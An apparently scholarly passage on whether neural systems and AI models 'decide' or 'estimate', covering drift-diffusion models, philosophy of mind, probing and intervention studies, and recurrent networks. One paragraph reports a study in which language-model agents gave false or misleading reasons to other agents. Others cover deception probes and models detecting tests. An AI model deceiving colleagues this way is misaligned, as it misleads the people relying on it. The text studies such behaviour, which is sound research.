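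Agents need such policies because neurons are noisy. If a monkey sees exactly the same display several times, a neuron in its visual cortex may fire 10 times on one showing, 6 on the next and 17 on another. Averaging over many neurons reduces this variability only by a factor of about three, because the neurons tend to fluctuate together. The rest of the brain cannot detect that a count of 17 was a fluke. If it could, it would correct for the excess, and the noise would not cause mistakes.

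Shadlen and Roskies think noise in the brain matters because it makes policies necessary. They deny that it gives anyone freedom, though some philosophers think it could make room for free will by allowing a person to have chosen otherwise. In the formulas of the drift-diffusion model, an agent without noise (s = 0) makes no errors at any threshold, so it gains nothing by waiting longer. With noise, a higher threshold reduces errors but takes longer. Which threshold is better depends on how much the agent minds mistakes and delays, so the dots alone do not determine it. A policy can therefore reflect an agent's values and temperament, which are among the things we consider when we hold people responsible.

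Shadlen and Roskies acknowledge that having policies does not by itself make an agent responsible. The ten-line program has a policy too, in the line that sets A to 1, but the policy is the programmer's. They suggest that the basal ganglia, structures in the brain, may adjust the threshold according to how well the current policy is working. This would help to make the policy the animal's own, but ownership must require something more, because a few more lines of code would let the program adjust its threshold in the same way. They agree about randomness with Keshet, who denies that sampling makes a language model the author of its choices.

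### Deciding as a useful description

Dennett demands much less. In what he calls the intentional stance, we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. People who play against a chess computer do this when they assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett holds, roughly, that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, it really has beliefs and goals. On this view, a system makes decisions if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

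The ten-line program fails this test, as it should, because attributing a goal to it does not help anyone predict whether it will print "right" or "left". The version that compares two light meters is a less clear case. Assuming that it wants to name the brighter side predicts its answers, but so does simply saying that it prints the name of the brighter side. Attributing a goal is most useful when a system pursues the same end by many different means.

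In *Trilemma*, each AI agent represented an employee of a simulated company and had to help divide up a team's work over a chat system. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague, Bob, who had repeatedly harassed people. Their instructions told them to keep private information to themselves, but other agents pressed them for reasons. Among agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed that the employee was well suited to a task she was unprepared for, and others brought up scheduling problems. These excuses seem unrelated unless one attributes to the agents the goal of keeping their employees away from Bob.

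*Trilemma* cites Dennett in defence of its human-like vocabulary, but its conclusion is weaker than his. It defines deception by behaviour, as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false, and leaves out intention. This is sensible because, in many of the reasoning texts, the agents mention evidence against a claim and then play the problem down, in one case by calling the claim "a stretch". Someone taking the intentional stance can still say that the agent decided to deceive, because that description predicts what it does. On Mele's account, it is doubtful that the agent decided to deceive, because it may never have formed an intention to do so.

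### Treating a label as evidence

Critics object that researchers observe a behaviour, give it a psychological name, and then treat the name as evidence for that mental state. *Lessons from a Chimp* presents the intentional stance as a human tendency that misleads people. One of its examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing.

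Dennett has a good answer to this example, since predictions based on the horse's arithmetic would fail without the trainer. The criticism is more damaging when researchers describe a system with a word but have not tested the predictions the word implies. In one study, language models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from a test of a model, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares this to an image classifier that can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones. That ability would not show that the classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors. The paper also asks whether a system that can play many roles has any goals of its own, since an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone.

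Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims by the evidence they need. Behavioural evidence shows how often a system does something in a given set-up. Functional evidence shows what effect the behaviour has, such as whether it misleads users. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and requires an intervention, such as removing something from the model's activations. Gupta and colleagues complain that researchers often collect behavioural evidence but describe it in words that suggest a cause inside the model. "Decided" can be such a word, because a statement that a model decided to call a tool may rest only on how often it called one, or on a probe.

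Even behavioural measurements depend on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers using different automated judges and cut-offs, the proportion that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tested two published deception probes on honest text that had some surface features of deception, such as a model openly playing a game of giving only wrong answers or translating someone else's lie. The probes often classified this text as deceptive. A probe for the decision to call a tool could fail similarly if it responded to any request that mentions the tool.

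Gupta and colleagues cite a good example of causal evidence from a study of how models refuse harmful requests. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their general abilities stayed about the same.

Gupta and colleagues think researchers can keep using words like "deception" if they define them for each study. *Trilemma* does this, so the two papers are closer than one might expect. Some people think the possible dangers of AI are too serious to wait for strong evidence, and note that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions, but not that it can justify describing a question as settled.

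### Inner findings and behaviour

Causal evidence from inside a model may not show which mental state, if any, researchers have found. Researchers often list the features of a mental state, look for something in the model that has them, and conclude that the model is in that state. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that this procedure is unreliable unless researchers also observe how the model behaves in a wide range of circumstances.

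Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. A lawyer might accept that a client is innocent during a trial without believing it. Both states guide what a person does, but belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. Current probes are too crude to tell the two apart. To find out which state a model is in, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see how the model's behaviour changes.

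Friedman and Duede's discussion of intention is closer to the question of deciding. They consider a paper by Williams about experiments in which a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The model represents a final word in advance, but a rival word continues to influence how it completes the line. Williams takes this as a sign that the model is not committed to the final word in the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B available. A rejected option can therefore still influence what people do after they have decided.

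The experiment on rats that heard clicks is a good example of what Friedman and Duede ask for, because Luo and colleagues checked the change in neural activity against the rats' behaviour before calling it commitment.

Behaviour alone is not enough either, because different mechanisms can produce the same responses. Friedman and Duede do not propose to stop looking inside models. They borrow an example from a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation, but once biologists know that birds fly by flapping their wings, they can ask what the feathers contribute.

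### Whether decisions cause actions

Researchers usually test whether some internal activity is a decision by checking whether it affects what the system does. The psychologist Thomas James thinks this is a mistake, because decisions do not cause actions. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (*Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, 2026), he starts from the principle that only physical things have physical effects. A decision, he argues, is an abstract description of what the nervous system does, much as a centre of gravity is an abstract description of how an object's mass is arranged. An object's centre of gravity changes when part of the object moves, but it cannot itself move the object. Similarly, the activity of neurons causes both the action and the experience of deciding, and neither of these causes the other.

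James also adapts an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. When a university's president brings in the police to deal with a protest, people may say that the university brought them in, although the university is only an abstraction and the president is the real person who did it.

This example shows what is wrong with the argument. If a university cannot cause anything because it is only a description of people and buildings, then a president cannot cause anything either, because a person is in the same sense only a description of cells. James needs a reason to stop at persons or at neurons, and he does not give one. Mele describes some more common positions, including one on which an intention is a brain state and so has whatever effects that state has. Mele also points out that no experiment could separate an intention from the corresponding brain state to test the effects of each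 alone. An experiment therefore could not show that only the brain state has effects.

James also claims, more plausibly, that the brain has no separate decision stage between sensing and moving. LIP and the superior colliculus both help to control eye movements, so the monkeys' decisions may depend on the same areas as their movements. But silencing part of the colliculus made the monkeys accumulate more evidence before they chose the affected target. Something in the brain therefore plays the role of the model's threshold, even if no area is devoted to it.

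James compares people to a robot that follows walls and appears to do so deliberately. Neuroscience News' *Why the Brain Doesn’t Need Choices to Generate Intent* quotes him as saying that we know the robot makes no decisions because it has no systems built into it for making them. That may be a fair inference about the robot, but it would not work for a trained neural network. Training determines what the network computes, so nobody can tell from the design alone whether it has a mechanism for making decisions.

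### Whether a part can decide

Even if decisions cause actions, it may be a mistake to say that a brain area like LIP, or one layer of a network, makes them. Bennett and Hacker think that only a whole creature can decide. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they consider the claim that the brain thinks to be senseless rather than false. If they are right, no experiment could support or refute it. They also think that neuroscientists who replace the mind with the brain keep Descartes's mistaken picture of how the mind relates to behaviour.

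Bennett and Hacker rely on Wittgenstein, who thought that words like "sees" and "conscious" make sense only when applied to a living human being or something that behaves like one. Neither LIP nor a layer of a network behaves like a human being. An AI agent that negotiates with colleagues does to some extent, so this objection is stronger against claims about a network's parts than against claims about the agent.

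Another group of philosophers, including Dennett, says that parts can do something like deciding, provided that it is simpler than what the whole does. Figdor describes this view, called homuncular functionalism, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* and argues against it. We can't explain how people tie their shoes by supposing that a homunculus, or little man, in the head knows how to do it, because we would then have to explain how he does it. The explanation has to divide the task among parts that do different and simpler things, and keep dividing until it reaches parts whose work requires no intelligence. Dennett therefore answers Bennett and Hacker by saying that parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of a person's capacities.

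Figdor thinks that the parts of a whole need not do different or simpler tasks than the whole does, because scientists often attribute the same activity to both. A piano string and its molecules both vibrate, and a planet and the nuclei of its atoms both rotate. This may not hold for objects, since nobody could explain what a dog is by saying that it is made of tiny dogs. But rotating is the same activity at every scale, and physicists have equations for telling what rotates. She proposes that the drift-diffusion model can similarly be used to tell what decides, which extends her Literalism from whole creatures to their parts.

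She is right that an explanation can mention the same activity twice without being circular. The decisions of a committee's members help explain the committee's decision, as long as we also say how the committee combines their votes. How each member decides is a further question. But the comparison between deciding and rotating is weaker, because anything that satisfies the equations for rotation rotates, while a gambler's money can satisfy the equations of the drift-diffusion model without deciding anything.

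The account of neural noise in Shadlen and Roskies is a useful test case. Each cortical neuron receives some inputs that raise its voltage and about as many that lower it, so the voltage wanders at random until it reaches a threshold and the neuron fires. If firing requires a net rise of 20 steps, the neuron will typically need about 400 inputs. A kind of accumulation to a threshold therefore happens inside each neuron, and another happens in the combined activity of the neurons that add up evidence about the dots.

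Figdor could say that both the neuron and the monkey decide, if the model fits both. A homuncular functionalist would say that the neuron does something simpler, which helps to explain how the monkey decides. Bennett and Hacker would say that only the monkey decides and that the neuron just fires. The homuncular description seems the most natural. The neuron's inputs make it more or less likely to fire, but they count as evidence about the dots only because the neuron is part of a larger system that is trying to find out which way the dots are moving.

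### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ over six features, and a system could have some of them without the others:

- Alternatives: whether more than one outcome must be possible at the start. Brembs thinks so, and doubts that a feeding leech has any alternative to staying put.
- Sensitivity to evidence: whether the choice must depend on information that bears on it. It must in the dot task, but not when someone picks an arbitrary moment to flex a wrist.
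- Commitment: whether there must be a point after which further evidence no longer changes the choice. Shadlen and Roskies make commitment part of their definition.
- Control of action: whether the decision must help to bring about what the system does. James denies that any decision does.
- Reasons: whether the system must choose one option because of something that counts in its favour. Krakauer requires this, while Mele allows decisions between options that a person is indifferent about.
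- Ownership: whether the choice must come from the system's own policies, and not just from settings that an engineer chose. This matters most to people who want to hold the system responsible.

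## When an internal quantity counts as an estimate

In the drift-diffusion model, a running total triggers a choice when it reaches a threshold. On the usual interpretation, it also represents how strongly the evidence so far favours one option. A quantity can trigger a choice without representing evidence, as a gambler's money does when he quits on reaching a set amount. So finding a quantity in a network that rises and falls like a running total doesn't show what it estimates, or whether it estimates anything.

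### Information, use and error

Philosophers usually treat this as a question about representation. Most require that the quantity carry information about its target and that the system use it to stand for that target. Many add that it must be possible for the quantity to be wrong.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured as entropy, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left after learning Y. If dots are equally likely to move left or right, the uncertainty about their direction is 1 bit. An internal state that matches the direction 90% of the time, whether the dots move left or right, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information.

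Carrying information is an easy condition to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. Yetman says the map represents the streets for someone who navigates by it, because the information about the streets helps guide what that person does and the information about the ink does not. The use also has to suit the content. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using the map, but not its information about Toronto.

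It is harder to explain how an internal state could be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, under the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the state, is 1. Information in this sense cannot be false, so a theory that allows error must rely on something else, for instance what evolution or training selected the state to track.

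Yetman does not include the possibility of error among the conditions. Yetman thinks accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, since a traveller who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost. That is a fair point about explanation, but the condition is hard to drop for estimates, because an estimate must be able to be too high or too low.

Millière and Buckner describe a way to test for error. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. It may have got the subject's grammatical number wrong, or it may have got the number right and made a mistake later. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and pushing them towards "singular" corrects the verb, it is more likely that the model got the number wrong.

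### What decoding leaves open

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, and the probe may do some of the computation itself. Suppose one unit in a network counts the items that favour "right", another counts the items that favour "left", and nothing in the network compares them. A probe that gives these units weights of +1 and −1 will recover the difference between the counts perfectly, but the probe is doing the subtraction.

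*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic network the input determines every activation, so the activations contain no information that the input lacks. A powerful enough probe could work out the lead from the input alone. Researchers want to know whether the network has put the information into a form it can use. One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success with the real labels shows little about the network.

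The network may also not use the information that a probe recovers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The brain experiments raised the same problem. Activity in LIP predicted monkeys' choices well, but the monkeys in one study judged motion about as accurately with part of LIP silenced.

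A probe can also miss activity that affects a network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions with others changed the network's answer, although a probe recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

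Interventions also need care, because a model's later layers can respond to an artificially strengthened signal even if they give it little weight in an ordinary run. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), models that answer questions about speech carried decodable information about a speaker's intonation, but their answers reflected only part of it. The answers shifted when the researchers strengthened the signal.

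### A lead of four items

Even when a network uses a quantity, it may be unclear what the quantity is an estimate of. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, write that models of simple decisions have long assumed that the brain estimates the log-likelihood ratio, but that for tasks like judging moving dots, the connection with that ratio may be hard to make.

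Suppose a network receives a series of items from a source, each pointing left or right, and has to output the correct side. The two sides are equally likely beforehand, and each item points to the correct side with probability 0.6, the source's reliability. Researchers find a unit whose activity rises with every "right" item and falls with every "left" item. When the network has received four more "right" items than "left" items, what is the unit's activity an estimate of?

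It could be the difference between the counts, which is 4; the log odds that "right" is correct, which are 4 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.62; or the probability that "right" is correct, which is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁶²) = 0.84. As long as the reliability stays at 0.6, each of these determines the other two, so a probe that can read one can also read the others with the right formula.

Now change the reliability to 0.75 and keep the same lead:

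| Reliability | Count difference | Log odds | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.62 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4.39 | 0.99 |

If the unit's activity stays the same, the unit tracks the count, and if its activity rises, the unit tracks the log odds or the probability. To tell those two apart, researchers can look at the effect of each further item. With a reliability of 0.6, another "right" item always adds 0.405 to the log odds, but it raises the probability by 0.10 when the sides are level and by only 0.05 when "right" is four ahead.

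The network must have some way to detect that the reliability has changed, such as a cue at the start of the series, and it must have learned in training what the cue means. Otherwise, unchanged activity could mean either that the unit is a correct count or that it is an estimate of the log odds that is now much too low. The recording would look the same in both cases, so only the unit's training and use could show whether it was in error.

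An intervention on the unit would complete the test by showing how later processing uses its activity. The network chooses between a sure 0.9 points and a gamble that gives 1 point if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. With a lead of four, it should take the sure points when the reliability is 0.6, because the gamble's expected value is only 0.84 points, and it should gamble when the reliability is 0.75. The experimenter then holds the unit at its usual level for a lead of four with a reliability of 0.6, and switches the cue to 0.75. If later processing uses the activity as a count, it still has to combine that count with the reliability, so the network should switch to the gamble. If later processing uses the activity as log odds or a probability, which already includes the reliability, the network should keep taking the sure points.

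The test would need adjusting if other units carried the same quantity, since they could compensate for the one that the researchers held fixed. Howard and colleagues propose that the brain spreads the quantity over two sets of neurons. Neurons in one set fire more as the total approaches a threshold, at rates of increase that differ from neuron to neuron. Each neuron in the other set responds most at a particular position between the two thresholds. The pattern of activity across many neurons would then carry the estimate, and holding one neuron fixed would change little.

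### Value estimates

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, provides some of the clearest estimates in artificial systems. The value of a situation is the total reward to expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Temporal-difference learning improves an estimate of this value after every step, without waiting for the final outcome. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it computes

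δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the current estimate, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how much each step changes the estimate. The temporal-difference error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose room A leads to room B, and leaving room B earns 1 point. V(A) and V(B) both start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On the first trip, moving from A to B produces no error, and leaving B produces an error of 1, which raises V(B) to 0.5. On the second trip, entering B produces an error of 0.5 before any reward arrives, which raises V(A) to 0.25. Leaving B then raises V(B) to 0.75. If the reward fails to appear on the third trip, the error on leaving B is −0.75. V meets all the conditions because the equations define what it estimates, the learner uses it, and the learner corrects it when it is wrong.

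Figdor's other main case for Literalism uses this model. Neuroscientists have linked temporal-difference errors to dopamine neurons and have applied the model to the activity of single neurons. By her reasoning about flies, a good fit is evidence that the neurons have the capacity the model describes in whole animals. Her argument has a better starting point with "estimate" than with "decide", because the model specifies a target against which the value can be wrong. But a good fit doesn't show that anything downstream uses a neuron's activity as a value or as an error.

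Engineers often build in value estimates deliberately. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains an estimator on a language model's activations to predict how much reward the model's answer will earn. The training procedure compares the actual reward with this prediction, so that a success counts for more when the predicted reward was low. The prediction is plainly an estimate, and the training procedure uses it, but the language model need not use it when answering a question.

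Other researchers have looked for values and errors that language models compute internally. In the main experiment of *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B played a simple game. In each round it made two left-or-right choices and then saw its reward. Its weights did not change during the game, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. A temporal-difference model described its choices better than a model that ignored future rewards.

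The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference errors of the fitted model. Switching it off made Llama earn less and behave less like a temporal-difference learner. Switching off the feature least related to the errors did not make Llama's choices fit the learning model worse.

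Llama therefore seems to use this feature, but it is less clear that the feature works as an error. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the error share about a third of their variation, so the feature might instead track something related, such as how surprising the last event was. A better test would be to raise the feature just after one particular action. If the feature works as an error, Llama should then choose that action more often, and lowering the feature should make it choose the action less often.

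Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written solution as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. They trained a probe to predict this value and found that it needed the activations of less than 1% of the neurons at a given layer, which they call "value neurons". They used temporal-difference errors to train the probe, but this is not evidence that the language model itself computes such errors.

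Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Averaged over the four layers they tested, this cut one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of the layers, they also tested recall of facts, which barely changed. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may simply be ones with unusually large activations. The result also doesn't quite fit the loss of a value estimate, since a student who loses all sense of how well a solution is going may persist with a bad approach but can still do arithmetic. A more informative test would be to lower the value artificially halfway through a good solution and see whether the model abandons it.

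### Confidence

A person's confidence in an answer is an estimate of the probability that it is right. Researchers often look for something similar in language models by training probes, and what a probe finds depends on its labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as labels either whether an answer was correct or the fraction of 50 attempts at the same question that the model got right, so 35 correct attempts give a label of 0.7.

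Both labels describe the model's accuracy, which may be quite different from its confidence. If a model is overconfident about certain topics, a good probe will learn to predict lower accuracy for them. The probe's readings will then be more accurate than the model's own estimate, which makes them a poor measure of that estimate.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the quantity behind a model's stated confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence. Steering the activations at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model evaluates its answer immediately and retrieves the result when asked for a rating.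 Steering at the token after the line break had no effect, although a probe could read confidence there too.

In the most convincing experiment, researchers took the vector at the line break from a question on which the model had low confidence and inserted it at the same place for a question on which it had high confidence. The model's confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Swapping vectors between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect, so the vector at the line break seems to carry information specific to confidence.

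That quantity is also more than a by-product of choosing the answer. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues compare this with theories that people evaluate a decision separately from making it, which would explain how someone can notice an error just after committing it.

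Gemma's confidence meets the conditions fairly well. The ratings carry information, because a correct answer received a higher rating than an incorrect one about 71% of the time. The ratings can be wrong, and the model uses the activity at the line break to produce them. However, that activity might represent the probability that the answer is right or only the rating that suits such an answer, and these experiments measured only the rating. Kumaran and colleagues cite later work in which a signal just after the answer seems to help models detect their own errors. A second use of this kind would support the view that the activity represents the probability of being right.

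An intervention can also show that a model uses some activity in a way that doesn't match the probe's label. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. It found a direction in the model's activations that a probe could use to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Pushing the activations towards "correct" made the model assign slightly less probability to its answer and did not change its accuracy. If the model used this direction as an estimate of being right, the push should have made it favour its answer more, so the direction seems to affect the output in some other way.

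### Separating a belief from the rule for choosing

Inferring an estimate from choices is difficult because every choice also depends on a rule. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the estimate from the rule. In their game, each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is biased.

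Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can calculate what a perfect reasoner should believe after each press. Their model of behaviour distorts this belief with a memory parameter, β, which gives extra weight to early or to late evidence. A second parameter, κ, sets how strictly the final choice follows the distorted belief. Leaving aside any preference for particular buttons, the probability of choosing a button is proportional to its probability under that belief, raised to the power κ.

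Suppose a player's belief gives the four buttons probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With κ = 1, the player chooses the first button 60% of the time. With κ = 3, this rises to 96%, and with κ = 0 it falls to 25%, which is random guessing. A player who guesses at random may therefore have accurate beliefs but not act on them.

Forty-six people completed 100 games each, and the researchers tested a wide range of language models. People found the biased button about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy. The researchers tested eight models with both little and extended reasoning text. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. The fitted parameters suggest that the models weighted early and late evidence more evenly and followed their beliefs more strictly.

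However, the fit can't fully separate the player's belief from the rule for choosing. The equations multiply the strength of the belief by the strictness of the rule, so halving one and doubling the other leaves every predicted choice the same. A player who gives each piece of evidence half its proper weight therefore looks the same as one who weighs it correctly but chooses less strictly. The researchers avoid this problem by calculating the strength of the belief from the true probabilities. This assumes that the player weighs evidence correctly, except for any effect of its position in the series.

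Activations could in principle settle the matter. Guiomar and colleagues recorded them from gpt-oss-20b and examined one game in detail. In that game, the evidence favoured button C at first and button A from about round 11. With extended reasoning, the activations moved from the region typical of choosing C to the region typical of choosing A, but with little reasoning they stayed near the C region. This matches the fitted model, but the researchers defined the regions by the buttons gpt-oss-20b chose, so the movement could reflect a change in belief or only a change in choice. They describe the evidence as correlational and suggest interventions as the next step.

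### Chalmers's proposal

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using internal evidence much more ambitiously, to work out an AI system's propositional attitudes from its computations and its environment. These are attitudes toward a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or intending to make it true. They include credences, or subjective probabilities, such as 25% confidence that it will rain. He calls the long-term goal "thought logging". A log for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, assigns a certain move a 0.8 probability of winning, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

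Attributing an estimate to a network requires knowing more than which concepts are active. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when a system represents a complete proposition, it could believe the proposition, want it to be true, or only be supposing it for the sake of argument.

Chalmers finds problems with every current method. To train a probe, researchers must already know the truth about whatever it is supposed to read. They can know the positions of pieces on a board, but realistic cases are much harder. Credences are especially hard because researchers have no independent record of how confident the system was. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probing to probabilities or goals. A probe also covers only the propositions that researchers thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders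 can find unexpected features, but these tend to be concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. Reasoning text already comes in sentences, but it can be an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

Nobody has a complete account of what gives an internal state its content, and this gap underlies these practical problems. Chalmers thinks that explaining content by the information a state carries works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts like democracy. Explaining it by how the state is used works better for those concepts, but often leaves several interpretations open.

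Millière and Buckner report further reasons to doubt that researchers can measure a language model's credences. Keeling and Street argue that stated confidence varies with the randomness of sampling, that agreement between repeated answers depends on settings the user controls, and that the probability of a token is not the probability of a proposition. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. This is a serious failure in a measure of credence, since someone who is 80% sure it will rain should be 20% sure it won't.

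Chalmers argues that even if AI systems have no minds, researchers can study their "generalized" propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Keshet, who denies that a thermometer can be mistaken, would presumably disagree. But a thermostat is a better candidate for such attitudes than a thermometer, because it uses its own reading to control the heating.

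### How much each word demands

Even a thermostat's reading is an estimate of the temperature by the conditions above, because it carries information about the room, controls the heating and can be too high. It is more doubtful that the thermostat decides to turn on the heating. It compares a quantity with a threshold but doesn't add up evidence, so even the technical use of "decide" doesn't apply. It also doesn't commit to a choice, because it reverses itself whenever the temperature changes.

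An estimate requires no alternatives, reasons or commitment, and a system can keep revising it indefinitely. A person can also decide without estimating anything. Mele allows that someone who picks an arbitrary moment to flex a wrist has decided, even though there is no quantity the person needs to estimate correctly.

Researchers can identify a decision, in the technical sense, without knowing what a network's internal total represents, but to call that total an estimate they must say what it estimates. Suppose a network stops when one side is eight items ahead and the reliability is always 0.6. It stops at the same point whether its total is a count or the log odds, so researchers could find the threshold and call what happens there a decision without knowing which of the two the total represents.

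## Recurrent networks trained on decision tasks

Recurrent networks are the artificial networks most like the accumulation-to-threshold model, because they can carry a running total from one step to the next. Neuroscientists have built some by hand to explain how neurons could add up evidence, and have trained others on tasks like those given to monkeys. They can inspect every connection in these networks, which they can't do in a brain.

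### Two populations in competition

Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, started from a simulation of 2,000 spiking neurons and simplified it until only two changing quantities remained. These quantities, S₁ and S₂, measure how strongly two populations of neurons are acting through their slow connections. The first population favours "right" and the second "left". The first obeys

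dS₁/dt = −S₁/τ + γ(1 − S₁)·r₁

r₁ = H(J₊S₁ − J₋S₂ + I₀ + I₁ + noise)

and the second obeys the same equations with the labels 1 and 2 swapped. Here r₁ is the population's firing rate, and the function H converts its total input into that rate. The population excites itself with strength J₊, and the other population inhibits it with strength J₋. I₀ is constant background input and I₁ is input from the moving dots. Without firing, S₁ fades with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. If the dots move right with coherence c, I₁ is proportional to 1 + c and I₂ to 1 − c.

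Before the dots appear, both populations fire at a low, steady rate. The dots increase the input to both, which makes the low state unstable, and the two rates rise together. The motion or the noise then pushes one population's rate slightly above the other's. That population excites itself more and inhibits the other more, so the difference grows until the network reaches one of two stable patterns. With the settings for the simplest version of the model and 0% coherence, one population ends up firing at about 30 spikes per second and the other at about 1.

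An attractor is a stable pattern that nearby states move towards, and the states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The boundary between the two basins contains a balanced state, called a saddle, in which both populations fire at about 11.5 spikes per second. The slightest lead by either population moves the network slowly away from the saddle. With the same settings, a small lead grows by a factor of 2.7 in about 230 milliseconds, more than twice the time constant of the slow connections. The network can therefore add up evidence for longer than its individual parts retain it. When Wong and Wang replaced the slow connections with fast ones, they could hardly get decision times above 200 milliseconds.

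Rightward motion enlarges the basin for "right", so the network usually starts inside it. The network makes an error only if noise pushes its state across the boundary, and on the way the state tends to pass near the saddle, where it moves slowly. Errors therefore take longer than correct choices, as they did in the monkeys. The basic drift-diffusion model doesn't reproduce this unless its drift rate can vary between trials. Above a coherence of about 70%, the attractor for the wrong answer disappears and the network makes no errors.

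The model reached 82% accuracy at 7.2% coherence, close to the 7.4% at which the monkeys did. This match is weaker evidence for the model because Wong and Wang had slightly adjusted the connection strengths to reproduce the monkeys' reaction times. The model's explanation for slow errors is more convincing because it follows from the shape of the basins of attraction.

### Accumulator, threshold and commitment

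The difference S₁ − S₂ is the closest thing in this network to a decision variable, but it doesn't reflect all the evidence equally. *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence* points out that an attractor pulls harder as the network approaches it, so early input has a strong effect on the choice. Wong and Wang could make the network behave roughly like a drift-diffusion process by weakening the self-excitation, but then its firing rates were too low and its reaction times too long to match the monkeys' data.

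The simulation records a choice when either population reaches a threshold of 15 spikes per second, then adds 100 milliseconds for seeing and moving. Wong and Wang chose this threshold, and the equations don't change when a population crosses it on its way from 11.5 to 30 spikes per second. They acknowledge that their model, like the drift-diffusion model, assumes that some other system detects the crossing and starts a response.

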